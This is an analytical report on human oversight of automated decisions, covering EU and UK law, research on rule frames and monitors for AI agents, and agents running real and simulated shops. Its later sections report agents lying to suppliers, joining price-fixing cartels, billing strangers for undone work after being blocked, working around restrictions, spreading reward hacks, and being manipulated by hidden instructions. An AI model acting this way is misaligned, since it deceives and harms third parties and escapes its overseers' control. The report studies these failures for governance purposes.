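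The national governments seem to have wavered on changing Article 22. Their first compromise text appeared to drop the changes, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). A draft from May, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), brings back the language of a right not to be subject to automated decisions, but its preamble also confirms that a company may automate a decision that a human could take. The governments agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) reports that the European Parliament should settle its position in February, after which negotiations can begin. The current Article 22 remains in force until lawmakers agree.

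Another part of the package affects the right to an explanation, which people exercise by asking a company for access to their data. Turki (2026) notes in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* that Uber drivers used such requests to defend their rights as workers. The Commission proposed letting companies refuse requests that abuse the right for purposes other than data protection. An employer might then argue that a dismissed worker only wanted material for a lawsuit. Under the May draft, the employer would have to show that the worker intended to abuse the right, but the examples of abuse include requests meant to harm court proceedings.

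The UK has already loosened its rules. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK's version of the GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect in February 2026. Companies largely no longer need a special reason to let software make significant decisions. They can rely on most of the legal grounds for using personal data, including their own legitimate interests, though strict limits remain for sensitive data. They must still tell people about such decisions and let them comment, get a human to intervene and contest the result. The law treats a decision as solely automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement", and ministers can issue regulations on what counts as meaningful.

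### An invoice, a loan and a dismissal

The rules treat three common business decisions very differently:

| Decision | EU: GDPR, Article 22 | EU: AI Act, from December 2027 | UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing an invoice | Normally no restriction | Normally not high-risk | Normally no restriction |
| Refusing a person a loan | Software may decide alone only under an exception | High-risk, so trained staff must oversee the system | Software may decide alone, with safeguards |
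| Dismissing a worker | Software may decide alone only under an exception, which is hard to obtain | High-risk, so trained staff must oversee the system | Software may decide alone, with safeguards, but employment law also applies |

Sending an invoice to the right department doesn't significantly affect anybody, so a company can fully delegate the task to AI. Small changes can alter this. If an AI system assigns invoices to clerks according to how fast each one works, it becomes high-risk, because the AI Act's list includes allocating tasks on the basis of individual behaviour. A self-employed supplier might also claim to be significantly affected if a fraud filter held up her payment for months.

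To refuse a loan by machine alone, a lender can try to rely on the contract exception, which is currently narrow, or ask for explicit consent, which may be invalid if the applicant has no real alternative. The EU's Consumer Credit Directive of 2023 adds a right to human review whenever a credit assessment involves automated processing of personal data, even if an officer made the final decision. These rules apply even where software decides better than people, so the US car lender's software would need an exception in the EU although its loans earned more than the underwriters' loans. Withholding a second offer from an applicant who already has one is probably too minor for Article 22 to apply.

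An employer would struggle to show that dismissing workers by software is necessary for their contracts, and workers' consent is rarely free because their income depends on the employer. For people who work through platforms such as Uber, the EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 requires a human to make any decision to suspend or end their contract or account. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put this into national law. This rule is a much clearer ban on full delegation than Article 22, because a platform can't avoid it by relying on a contract or the worker's consent.

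### Does mandatory oversight protect people?

Supporters of these rules can point out that software handles some facts and risks badly. For example, the data may not include a loan applicant's good reason for missing a payment. The GDPR's preamble also mentions the risk of discrimination, for instance by ethnic origin, health or trade union membership. A human reviewer can listen to the applicant, correct an error and take responsibility for the decision.

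Ben Green, who studies the use of algorithms in government, thinks that rules requiring human oversight can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and found that people are mostly unable to do the checking the policies require, so the policies give a false sense of security. This makes it easier for agencies to adopt faulty systems and for agencies and vendors to avoid responsibility when something goes wrong.

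The experiments on automation bias support the first point, but they mostly involve reviewers who see a case only on a screen, whereas someone who contests a decision can bring new facts. This is a good argument for a right to contest decisions before an independent reviewer, like the outside doctor who sided with Nick van Terheyden against Cigna, but it doesn't support having an employee approve every decision beforehand.

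Another reply to Green is that weak oversight is better than none. That is true unless the agency would have rejected the software without the reassurance of a human reviewer, and there is little evidence on how often that happens. The SCHUFA ruling reduces this danger somewhat, because a company can no longer count on a person's final sign-off to make an automated score lawful.

Before an agency could use an algorithm, Green would require it to justify the choice, provide evidence that the planned oversight works, and get approval after a public review. The AI Act imposes some similar duties on developers of high-risk systems, who must manage risks, test accuracy and take automation bias into account. But developers of credit and employment software generally assess their own compliance, and the Act doesn't require anyone to measure how many errors the human overseers catch. A bank could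 meet the requirements on competence, training and authority with staff who still miss most of the software's mistakes.

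## AI agents that choose their own steps within set limits

The AI Act requires organisations to have trained staff oversee high-risk software, but each organisation still has to work out which actions the software may take. Process researchers are working on this problem for AI agents. In a March 2026 research manifesto, Calvanese and colleagues propose that an organisation give its agents goals and a set of limits, called a frame, and let them choose how to reach the goals within it. People would then exercise most of their judgement in setting the goals and the frame, before the agents handle any cases.

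The manifesto's example is onboarding new suppliers. A buyer agent invites suitable suppliers to quote, compares the quotes and decides who gets the contract. Supplier agents then deliver within the agreed time. Any of these agents may be a person or an AI system.

### Rules about results instead of steps

Traditional process software follows a list of steps. When a company rejects a supplier, the software might look up the contact person, record the rejection and send an email, always in that order. The frame in the manifesto mainly defines what agents must, may and must not do. A single prohibition, such as never deleting a rejected application without informing the supplier, could replace all three steps. The agent could then send the email first and update the records later.

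Calvanese and colleagues think agents need four capabilities to work this way. Framed autonomy lets an agent act freely within the rules while pursuing the goals of the whole process. Explainability means it can give people and other agents reasons for its actions. With conversational actionability, a manager can ask an agent about a supplier or have it pause a contract. Self-modification lets an agent change how it works, either for one supplier or for all later ones.

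Human approval is not among the four. The definition covers "fully autonomous systems with little to no intervention by any human agent". Calvanese and colleagues want human oversight built into agents that modify themselves, but they list when an agent should hand back control as an unsolved question. They present the manifesto mainly as a call for research and deliberately leave open how to build a frame.

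An agent that takes instructions in ordinary language is also easier to manipulate. A supplier could hide an instruction in its application for the buyer agent to award it full marks. The manifesto lists such hidden instructions as an open security problem. A frame can at least limit the damage, because an agent without access to the payment system can't pay anyone, even if a supplier has misled it.

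### Who decides the next step

In January 2026, Dumas and colleagues distinguished between who carries out each task in a process and who decides which task comes next. People, rule-based software or AI agents can fill either role, so the possibilities form a triangle instead of a line from manual to automated. A purchasing manager who has an agent read suppliers' certificates still directs the process. If a workflow program calls the same agent at a fixed point, the program's rules direct the process. In the agentic part of the triangle, an agent decides whether to ask for more documents, negotiate or drop the supplier. At the far corner, agents also carry out every task. Dumas and colleagues' example is agents that negotiate with suppliers and can close deals, but the source they cite is an experimental study.

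Who directs the process probably matters more for control than how many tasks the agents perform. If agents do six of seven tasks in a fixed order, the company knows that the compliance check will come before the contract. When an agent chooses the order, even one that does only a single task, the company knows this only if a rule requires it. Dumas and colleagues also describe triage, in which simple cases go to agents and sensitive ones to people. An agent that does this sorting decides which cases people see.

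Some developers keep the order of tasks fixed. *From Process Models to Composable Agentic Workflows* (2026) describes SemTalk, a system that turns process diagrams into running workflows and adds agents without replacing the explicit task order. *Organizational Memory for Agentic Business Process Execution* (2026) provides some evidence that this kind of guidance helps, citing earlier work in which agents carried out processes more reliably when given process rules.

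### One constraint, one goal and a plan

Software can only enforce a frame if it can tell whether an action breaks it. De Giacomo, Kampik and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Foundations of Agentic Business Process Management*, therefore write processes and goals in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events. The symbol ◇ means "at some point", ¬ means "not" and ∨ means "or". The expression p W q means that p holds until q happens, or forever if q never does. A very small frame for supplier onboarding could look like this:

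| | In words | In logic |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint | No contract before the compliance check | ¬sign W check |
| Goal | Every application ends in a contract or a rejection | ◇(sign ∨ reject) |
| Plan | Request the documents, run the check, then sign if the supplier passes and reject if not | |

The plan satisfies both the constraint and the goal, whatever the check finds. Signing first would break the constraint, and never answering the supplier would miss the goal. But rejecting every supplier without review would also satisfy both. To prevent that, the company would have to add another requirement, such as making an offer to every supplier that passes the check.

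De Giacomo and colleagues analyse strategies, which specify an agent's next action for every possible history of the case. Their method looks for strategies that reach the goal whatever happens outside the agent's control. If there are none, it looks for "best-effort" strategies. A strategy is best-effort if no other strategy succeeds in all the same situations and in at least one more. The permitted strategies form a guardrail. A monitor follows the events and flags an agent as responsible as soon as that agent makes a move that none of its permitted strategies could have produced.

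In the worst case, the time needed to build such a monitor grows roughly like 2 to the power of 2ⁿ, where n is the size of the specification. That is about 4 billion steps for n = 5 and 18 quintillion for n = 6. Once built, the monitor runs in time proportional to the number of events. De Giacomo and colleagues expect practical cases to be far easier than the worst case, but they report no experiments.

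Their own example, a travel expense process, shows how a strategy can meet every formal requirement and still be unacceptable. A traveller labels each trip as customer-facing or internal, and the process can't verify the label. An expense handler checks the documents for customer-facing trips, while a manager decides on internal ones. In one solution that meets everyone's goals, the traveller labels well-documented trips as customer-facing and all others as internal, and the manager approves every internal claim. The label then depends on the quality of the receipts rather than the purpose of the trip, which is allowed because no rule requires the label to be true. The traveller also labels trips this way when the agents choose their strategies separately, since the expense handler can meet its own goal by denying poorly documented claims.

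A buyer agent could do something similar if it assigned suppliers to risk classes and only the high-risk class needed an audit. The guarantees also apply only to facts as the system records them. De Giacomo and colleagues assume that agents see the full history of the case. If an agent mistook a forged certificate for a genuine one, the monitor would find no violation.

### Rules that software may break at a price

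Real rules often involve amounts and deadlines. *Supporting Autonomous Process Execution within a Multi-Perspective Constraint Frame via Numeric Planning* (Wittlinger, Acitelli and colleagues, 2026) adds both. In its example, a patient with a hip fracture and a normal temperature must have surgery within 36 hours of the assessment. A similar rule for suppliers might require a credit check in the 30 days before a contract worth €100,000 or more. The software treats the events so far as fixed and calculates the cheapest way to finish the case.

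Because rules can conflict, the software may break one in exchange for a set penalty. In the tests, each violation added a penalty of 1,000 and each hour of waiting added 10, so breaking a rule carried a smaller penalty than waiting more than 100 hours to comply with it. With these settings, the planner could sign without a credit check to save a week. A company that regards the check as mandatory would have to set a much higher penalty or forbid violations of that rule.

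Wittlinger and colleagues also point out that the cheapest plan may be one that never triggers a rule. A buyer agent could offer a contract for €99,999, or split a €120,000 contract in two. The car lender's underwriters did much the same when they made loans just below the threshold for an exception. Each contract would look normal to a person approving it, but a cluster just under €100,000 would stand out in the pooled figures.

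Wittlinger and colleagues built a prototype and tested it on 336 combinations of process model, rules and case history. The largest had seven rules and four past events. Finding a plan took at most 1.1 seconds on average, but preparing the problem for the planner took 2 to 34 seconds, increasing with the number of rules and parallel tasks. That is fast enough for a supplier process that lasts weeks. However, the test processes were synthetic, and the experiment did not assess whether a purchasing manager would have found the plans sensible.

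### Why did nobody review this supplier?

An agent's explanations are supposed to make up for some of the lost human involvement. In *XABPs* (Fettke, Fournier and colleagues, 2025), an agent built on a language model scored an application from a fictitious supplier, GreenBox Logistics, and explained the result. The application didn't mention data protection or any quality certification.

| Criterion | Weight | Score out of 10 | Points |
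|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 30% | 5 | 1.50 |
| Timeline | 25% | 4 | 1.00 |
| Compliance | 25% | 3 | 0.75 |
| Reputation | 20% | 4 | 0.80 |
| Total | | | 4.05 |

The total was below the threshold of 5, so the agent flagged the application for escalation. It explained that adding the missing compliance information would raise the score to 6.3, but even a perfect 10 for compliance would add only 1.75 points, for a total of 5.80. The agent also attributed 87% of the "score gap" to compliance and timeline, which account for only 55% of the points GreenBox lost. The basic advice was right, since a compliance score of 6.8 would have been enough to pass. But the explanation listed causal inference among its techniques, which could easily have led a reader to trust the figures. Fettke and colleagues wanted to show how to build explanations into an agent, and they expect a dedicated tool to replace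 the scoring in more robust systems. Such a tool should calculate the explanation with the same formula as the score.

They also want systems to answer questions about their own freedom, such as "Why can the process bypass manual review?" An agent could truthfully reply that the contract was worth less than €100,000 and that contracts below this limit need no review. An auditor would then know which rule applied, but not why the limit is €100,000 instead of €20,000. The agent can only explain that if whoever set the limit wrote down the reason.

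### Act, defer, ask or refuse

An agent doesn't have to choose between acting and breaking a rule. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Event Logs to Governed Action*, propose four legitimate responses, which could work like this for suppliers:

| Response | Example |
|---|---|
| Act | The supplier has passed every check and the contract is within the agent's limit |
| Defer | A certificate is still on its way, so the agent waits |
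| Ask | The contract exceeds the agent's limit, so a manager must approve it |
| Refuse | An employee tells the agent to skip the sanctions check, which neither of them may waive |

Each recommendation would come with its expected consequences, the conditions under which the agent may act, a record of the calculations and a label for the strength of the evidence. The labels include a mere association in past cases, an expert's assumption, an estimate adjusted for confounders and a verified intervention. UWV's email would have counted as an expert's assumption. The second loan offers relied on adjusted estimates from a log, and their test results came partly from generated outcomes, which Yang and colleagues treat as conjecture. With such labels, managers would have known that they needed a trial before relying on either policy.

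Yang and colleagues propose a benchmark, E2A-Bench, that would reward this restraint by counting a justified refusal as a success and acting on weak evidence as a failure. Nobody has built it yet. The scoring would need care, because an agent that always asks for approval would never overstep its authority, but a person would again have to approve every case.

Calvanese and colleagues suggest that an agent could hand a case to a person when its confidence falls below a threshold. This would help with an illegible certificate but not with a convincing forgery, because the agent would be wrongly confident that the forgery was genuine. The most dangerous unforeseen cases may look routine, so a company can't rely only on agents to recognise when they need help.

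### Checkpoints in the design and in the running process

A fixed checkpoint applies however confident the agent is. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) describes software that stands between agents and their tools and stops certain actions until a person responds. For a buyer agent, signing a contract could be such an action. Agents can also request a review. The software can let an action through, block it, remove part of its content or pass it to a person. This works only if every relevant action goes through the software, so an agent with another route to the contract system could bypass the checkpoint.

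Luo and Leon-Garcia built a prototype and ran three example applications 50 times each, introducing deliberate faults in half the runs. A script stood in for the human reviewer and approved every request, so the runs show that the software can stop an agent at a checkpoint, but not that a reviewer would catch a bad contract. A manager who approved everything, as Cigna's doctors allegedly did, would have produced the same result.

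*AI-Decision Checkpoints for AI-Augmented Business Process Management* places its checkpoints earlier, while people are still designing the process. The designers must justify each use of AI at six stages, from choosing a process to monitoring it. Amin Jalali, who developed the method, tried it in a master's course where 24 student groups redesigned customer onboarding at a fictional bank.

Most groups initially expected large time savings from an agent that reads incoming applications, and several thought it would halve the total time. In their simulations, however, cases waited mainly for two fraud investigators. Faster intake would only have lengthened that queue, so the groups gave the agent a lower priority. Several groups later added a human approval step after finding that their language model's output was unreliable. There was no comparison group, and Jalali both taught the course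 and judged the work. Still, by simulating and building the process, the students found problems they had missed when planning it. A company could test a frame for its buyer agent in the same way, with invented suppliers, before real ones apply.

### What the authors of a frame have to foresee

Setting limits for an agent lets people decide once instead of in every case, so the limits can only be as good as those people's foresight. This is a particular problem because agents are likely to get the cases nobody planned for. *A Process Harness for Uplifting Legacy Workflows to Agentic BPM* (2026) describes CUGA FLO, a system that adds agents to existing workflow software. The software keeps its fixed structure, and the agents respond to unexpected situations, which companies usually leave to people.

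The people who set an agent's limits don't have to foresee everything. A rule about a particular situation, such as a credit check for large contracts, works only if they thought of that situation. A cap of €500,000 a month on new contracts limits the loss whatever the cause, whether a forged certificate, a hidden instruction or a mistake nobody has imagined. A limit on unsold houses would have limited Zillow's losses in the same way. A list of permitted actions also blocks unforeseen ones, but it blocks useful actions as well as harmful ones.

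When several agents share the work, individual spending caps can block good contracts. Five buyer agents with €100,000 each will stay within an overall limit of €500,000, but an agent that needs €150,000 for a good contract will have to stop even if the others have spent nothing. A shared budget avoids this but requires the agents to coordinate.

Self-modification could again take the judgement away from humans. In the manifesto, changes that repeatedly work well in single cases can become part of the process model and then of the agent's frame. Calvanese and colleagues also want agents to learn which parts of the frame they can give less weight without violating safety or company policy. But rules against rare harms look useless most of the time. If one supplier in 1,000 is under sanctions, there is a 61% chance that 500 checks in a row will find nothing. An agent that learned from those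 500 cases would have evidence only of the delay the checks caused. Luo and Leon-Garcia avoid this problem by letting agents propose changes only within the existing limits, which a separate program with fixed rules enforces. Changing the limits requires separate authorisation.

It is also unclear who is liable when something goes wrong. Calvanese and colleagues write that an error could come from the software developer, the organisation that sets the frame, the provider of the AI model or the combined behaviour of several agents. The monitor that De Giacomo and colleagues describe could identify an agent that broke the rules. But if every agent followed the rules and the company still signed a ruinous contract, the monitor would report nothing, and investigators would have to start with the people who wrote the frame.

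## AI agents run a shop and other office processes

Most of the agents in the research on frames dealt with invented suppliers. Since 2025 a few companies have put agents in charge of real businesses, where customers sometimes misbehave. The first was a small shop in the San Francisco office of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how an agent running on Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed the shop for about a month in spring 2025 and lost money.

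### A refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad

The agent, nicknamed Claudius, decided what to stock, when to reorder, what to charge and how to answer customers. Customers wrote to it on the office's messaging system. It could search the web, keep notes and change the prices at the self-checkout. Staff from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, filled the shelves and, without telling Claudius, also acted as the wholesaler.

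Claudius found suppliers for unusual products quickly and refused to sell anything harmful, but it was much worse at setting prices. When employees started ordering tungsten cubes, Claudius quoted prices without checking the cost and sold the cubes at a loss. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius replied only that it would keep the request in mind. For a while, it also told customers to send payments to an account that didn't exist.

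Claudius also gave discounts to almost anyone who asked. Nearly all its customers were Anthropic employees, so its 25% employee discount applied to almost everyone. With that discount, an item bought for $8 and priced at $10 would sell for $7.50, at a loss. When an employee pointed out the problem, Claudius announced an end to discount codes but was offering them again within days.

On 31 March, Claudius referred to a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who didn't exist. The next morning, it told customers it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer. It then returned to normal, and Anthropic could not fully explain why the episode began or ended.

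### Checklists helped more than a chief executive

Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025) covers the months up to December. Claudius now ran on Claude Sonnet 4.0, then 4.5, and also had machines in New York and London. Few weeks still ended in a loss.

Better models don't fully explain the improvement, because Anthropic also changed the tools and instructions. Claudius could now always see what it had paid for each item, and it could collect a customer's money before placing an order. New instructions made it research the price and delivery time before answering a request. Anthropic counts such required steps among the most effective changes. They raised prices and lengthened waiting times, but made both more realistic.

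Anthropic did not fully delegate purchases to Claudius. It gave the agent no access to a payment system, so that it would always have to check with a person before buying anything. That person approved only payments to suppliers and had no say in discounts, refunds or promises to customers, where most of the trouble arose.

Anthropic added a second agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive to handle those decisions. Cash set sales targets and told Claudius that all financial decisions needed its approval. Discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items by half. But Cash approved 89% of requests to treat customers leniently, refunds tripled, and store credits doubled. A full refund loses the shop more revenue than a 20% discount on the same item, so fewer discounts did not necessarily mean more profit. Anthropic suspects that the shop started making money despite Cash.

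Cash was also unreliable at arithmetic. In one message, it reported revenue of $2,649.20 against a target of $15,000 and gave the remaining gap as $12,287.25, which is $63.55 too low. On some nights the two agents exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" until morning.

Customers could still trick the agents. One employee convinced Claudius, without any evidence, that his whole department had voted on a name for the chief executive, and Claudius then announced that a member of staff had been elected chief executive. After a report of shoplifting, Claudius began hiring a security guard at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. People had to step in each time. According to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), Wall Street Journal reporters whom Anthropic let test the shop also talked the agent into giving away its entire stock.

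### Can a second agent replace the human checker?

Claudius and Cash ran on the same underlying model, and Anthropic thinks this is why they shared so many blind spots. An employee once proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Both agents were ready to buy 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound. A 1958 US law bans such contracts, and the agents dropped the plan only when another employee told them so.

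Suppose customers make 100 requests that the shop should refuse, and the model wrongly accepts 20 of them. An equally accurate checker would let through 20% of those, or 4, if its mistakes were unrelated to the model's, but all 20 if it made exactly the same mistakes. If the checker is a copy of the model with the same information, the result is probably closer to 20, because the checker sees only requests that the first copy has already wrongly accepted.

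The employee who stopped the onion contract caught a problem the agents had overlooked. A checker running on another company's model might also have caught it, but Anthropic did not try that. Preventing simpler mistakes doesn't require a second opinion. A checkout system that rejects any price below cost would have prevented the losses on tungsten, and customers could not negotiate exceptions.

Agents that work together can also learn to cheat from each other. Sumer Vaid's *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (November 2026) found that agents which rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Rejecting the cheat gave little protection, and the habit carried over to new tasks. Vaid studied teammates, so the results may not apply to an agent whose only job is to check, but they are a reason to be careful about letting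 a checker have long conversations with the agent it is checking.

A third agent, which designed T-shirts and other custom goods for the shop, was more successful than Cash. Anthropic attributes this partly to a clear separation of roles. Claudius could concentrate on food and drink, and neither agent had to judge the other's work.

### A simulated year without breakdowns

The shop changed in too many ways at once to show what better models contribute, but a simulation can hold everything else constant. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) tested how well models manage a simulated vending machine over a long period. In February 2025, every model failed in some runs. Agents misread delivery schedules, lost track of orders or got stuck in long exchanges unrelated to the business, and they rarely recovered.

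This kind of breakdown has largely disappeared among the best models. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent starts with $500 and has one simulated year to make as much money as it can. The newer test is harder in some ways, because suppliers may try to cheat, deliveries arrive late and customers demand refunds. The leading models still work at a steady rate all year. Claude Opus 4.6 finished with an average of $8,018, and by September 2026 GPT-6 Astra had reached $15,515.

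Newer models are not always better. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 made less than Opus 5, and that Claude Fable 5.1 ended with only $5,422. It also gives the cost of running some of the models, which the score leaves out:

| Model | Final balance | Cost of running the model | Profit after that cost | Lied to suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
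| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | $810 | $14,205 | No |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $104 | $13,824 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $476 | $8,259 | Yes |

The last column records lies, which the bank balance doesn't reveal. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model could see the true figure or its reasoning shows that it made the number up. In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a can of soda but told a competing supplier that it paid $1.00, a price its own supplier had refused. The competing supplier matched the false price. Grok 4.7 wrote in its notes a policy of not telling suppliers when they had sent a shipment twice.

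In 2025 Claudius gave customers too much, while these agents often refuse refunds. This may be partly because the simulation's instructions tell the agent that only its bank balance at the end of the year counts. An owner who supervised the business by watching that balance would have noticed that Claudius was selling below cost, but would have mistaken the cheaper soda for good management. Someone would have to compare the agent's emails with its invoices to find the lie.

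Astra earned the most and never lied, so an agent can do well without deception. Some misconduct also disappears from one model to the next. When agents competed at the same location, Opus 5 proposed or joined a price-fixing cartel in all six of its games. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time, though it still lied to suppliers. An owner who replaces a model therefore has to check the new one's conduct too, even if it makes more money.

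### A shop and a café with human staff

Andon Labs has also moved from simulations to a real shop. In April 2026 it opened Andon Market in San Francisco and gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit, as reported in KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. Luna hires staff, sets prices, orders stock and deals with vendors, while human attendants greet customers and restock the shelves, according to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026).

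One of the founders says the arrangement has no human decision makers, but Fortune (2026) reports that Andon Labs, not Luna, formally employs the workers and guarantees their pay. In Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, Luna writes that it consults a "Board" when a tool breaks or it is unsure about strategy. Luna makes most decisions without asking, but it is still supervised and can ask for help. Its own account is weak evidence of how often people step in.

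In August, Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Many human managers would have done the same. However, Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that Luna had lost track of the attendance policy it had written, and someone had to remind it. An employer that applies its rules only when somebody brings them up can easily treat two workers differently for the same behaviour. In the EU, such an employer would also struggle to justify leaving a dismissal to software alone.

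Andon Labs had also opened a café in Stockholm in mid-April, with an agent called Mona that runs on Google's Gemini. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, reports that Mona started competently, arranging electricity and internet, advertising for staff and getting a permit for outdoor seating. Then it ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees, and on some days it ordered bread too late, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. According to Andon Labs, quoted in Willison (2026), Mona also ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove and 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches.

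Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs suspects that Mona's earlier orders drop out of its context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once. That could explain the gloves, and perhaps Luna's missing policy. It doesn't explain the eggs, which were a mistake even as a first order. Showing Mona its recent orders and stock might solve the memory problem, just as showing Claudius its costs helped with pricing. The eggs are a better argument for having a person confirm orders. Any barista would have known there was no stove, but the baristas discovered the mistakes only when the goods arrived.

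Neither business is doing well. By mid-May the café had sold $5,700 of food and drink and spent over $16,000 of its $21,000 budget, partly on setup. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that in November the café still had fewer than ten purchases on most days, and that on many days running the model cost at least as much as the café took in. The San Francisco shop was still losing money in September, after five months, although Luna had forecast that it would be profitable within three. A visitor that month found no customers there.

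We can't tell from these losses whether a human manager would do better, because Andon Labs has no comparable shop with one. Better ordering wouldn't make the café profitable. If each purchase is worth $8, ten a day bring in $80, less than one barista's daily wages. The café needs far more customers, and an agent that has learned to order eggs sensibly may still not know how to attract them.

### Fifteen new companies in 77 hours

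Finding customers was the main task in a test that Andon Labs published on 5 December 2026. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each founded five real businesses, with $1,000 for each business and no human help. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, the rules banned unsolicited messages to potential customers and required easy refunds and delivery within 24 hours. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* lists the sales and losses of each business, which add up as follows:

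| Model | Sales by its five businesses | Average loss per business | Smallest and largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 | $18 and $254 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 | $95 and $503 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 | $130 and $311 |

Astra came first because it spent little, including just $65 per business on advertising. It still lost money, so an agent that did nothing would have ranked higher. Profit over 77 hours is a poor measure of a new company because it includes the cost of finding customers but hardly any of the later sales. Fable's eleven sales may be more promising, though its businesses would need many more to cover their costs.

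Things went much worse in September, when another group, Bottleneck Labs, gave agents a similar task with hardly any rules. *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) reports that seven models each got $300, an unlocked computer and instructions to make as much money as possible in 72 hours. Grok 4.5 collected the addresses of about 780 job seekers from an online forum and sent them spam. Qwen 3.8 sent so many emails that its providers blocked it. It then used a payment service to bill strangers more than $12,000 for work it had not done. Nobody paid, and the researchers cancelled the invoices at once.

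The seven agents spent only about $360 of their $2,100 on real transactions, so overspending was not the problem. A spending limit works well when the agent can lose only its owner's money. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, for example, where Claude agents traded goods on behalf of employees, one agent had permission to buy itself a present for under $5 and offered $3 for 19 ping-pong balls. But a $300 spending limit does not stop an agent from demanding $12,000 from other people. To prevent that, the owner has to restrict whom the agent may contact and what it may send.

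Blocking one channel may not be enough, since Qwen switched from emails to invoices. Anthropic found the same tendency in its own models. Its report *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes unintended actions by Claude on real websites, most of them because Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations. A company could pause the agent and alert a person whenever an action is blocked, which would have stopped Qwen before the first invoice.

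### Single tasks in finance and research

Companies are much more likely to ask an agent to do part of an analyst's job than to found a business, but even in analyst work, current models fall short of what employers expect. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on actual tasks from Epoch AI, a research group. None met the standard Epoch sets for an employee, not even the two with the highest scores on Epoch's index of general capabilities.

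Vals AI's *Finance Agent* tests models on the research that financial analysts do. On 19 November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first, with 69.47% of its answers correct at a cost of $4.83 per test. Even that low price can be too high for simple work. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) compare models on 206 professional tasks and argue that Fable 5.2 is already too expensive for many tasks.

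An agent that is right 69% of the time can save an analyst a lot of work, but its errors add up when one task depends on another. If a report needs five such answers and the errors are unrelated, all five will be correct only 16% of the time. A company could have an analyst check just the doubtful answers if the agent can identify them. The accuracy score doesn't measure whether it can, and if the agent is equally confident about all its answers, the analyst has to check every one.

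## When human review is worth its cost: the cases compared

An analyst who has to check every answer from an agent may save little time, but skipping the checks lets errors through. All nine cases involved some version of this problem. The car lender and Zillow count as one case but have separate rows in the tables below, because letting software set prices had very different results for them.

| Case | Level of decision | How soon and how reliably results arrive | Did anyone test the intervention's effect? | Can the organisation undo the decision? |
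|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts with forecasts and explanations | Case | Never, since the cases were fictional | No | Often, while a case is still running |
| UWV's email | Policy | Within about two months, reliably | Yes, but the trial was inconclusive | No, but an email does little harm |
| Second loan offers | Case and policy | Acceptance within weeks, repayment over years | Only on stored and simulated cases | Not after the customer signs |
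| Choosing between process versions | Redesign | Late for slow cases, which misled the router | Only on replayed and simulated cases | For new cases, but not for those under way |
| Car loans | Case | Over several years, reliably | Yes, with random assignment | No |
| Zillow's house purchases | Case and policy | Within months, at resale | No | Only by reselling, often at a loss |
| Insurance denials | Case and policy | Rarely, because few patients appeal | No | On appeal, sometimes too late |
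| Credit scores under EU law | Case | Never for people wrongly refused | No | Yes, if the applicant contests it |
| Agents within a frame | Case, while people set the goals | Not yet known | Only in prototypes | Hardly, after both sides sign a contract |
| Agents that run shops | Case and policy | Sales within days, but lies can stay hidden | Not against a human manager | Purchases at a cost, dismissals with difficulty |

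Only UWV and the car lender ran a trial with a comparison group. In lending and insurance, the decisions that are hardest to undo also have the slowest or least complete results.

| Case | Errors that many cases share | Legal limits | What people added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts with forecasts and explanations | A misleading plot misleads every analyst | Not at issue | Knowledge of a missing confounder, but also faulty reasoning |
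| UWV's email | Everyone gets the same message | Few | The choice of an untested email |
| Second loan offers | Wrong effect estimates | Probably few | Nothing in the tests, though officers may know unrecorded facts |
| Choosing between process versions | All new cases follow the chosen version | Compulsory checks must stay | The designs and the measure of success |
| Car loans | Few in normal years, many in a pandemic | In the EU, a refusal by software alone needs an exception | Lower profits in normal years, perhaps fewer defaults after a shock |
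| Zillow's house purchases | The forecast of the whole market | None on the price | Higher prices, according to investors |
| Insurance denials | Mistakes in the list of codes | Some US states require a clinician | Allegedly little more than a signature |
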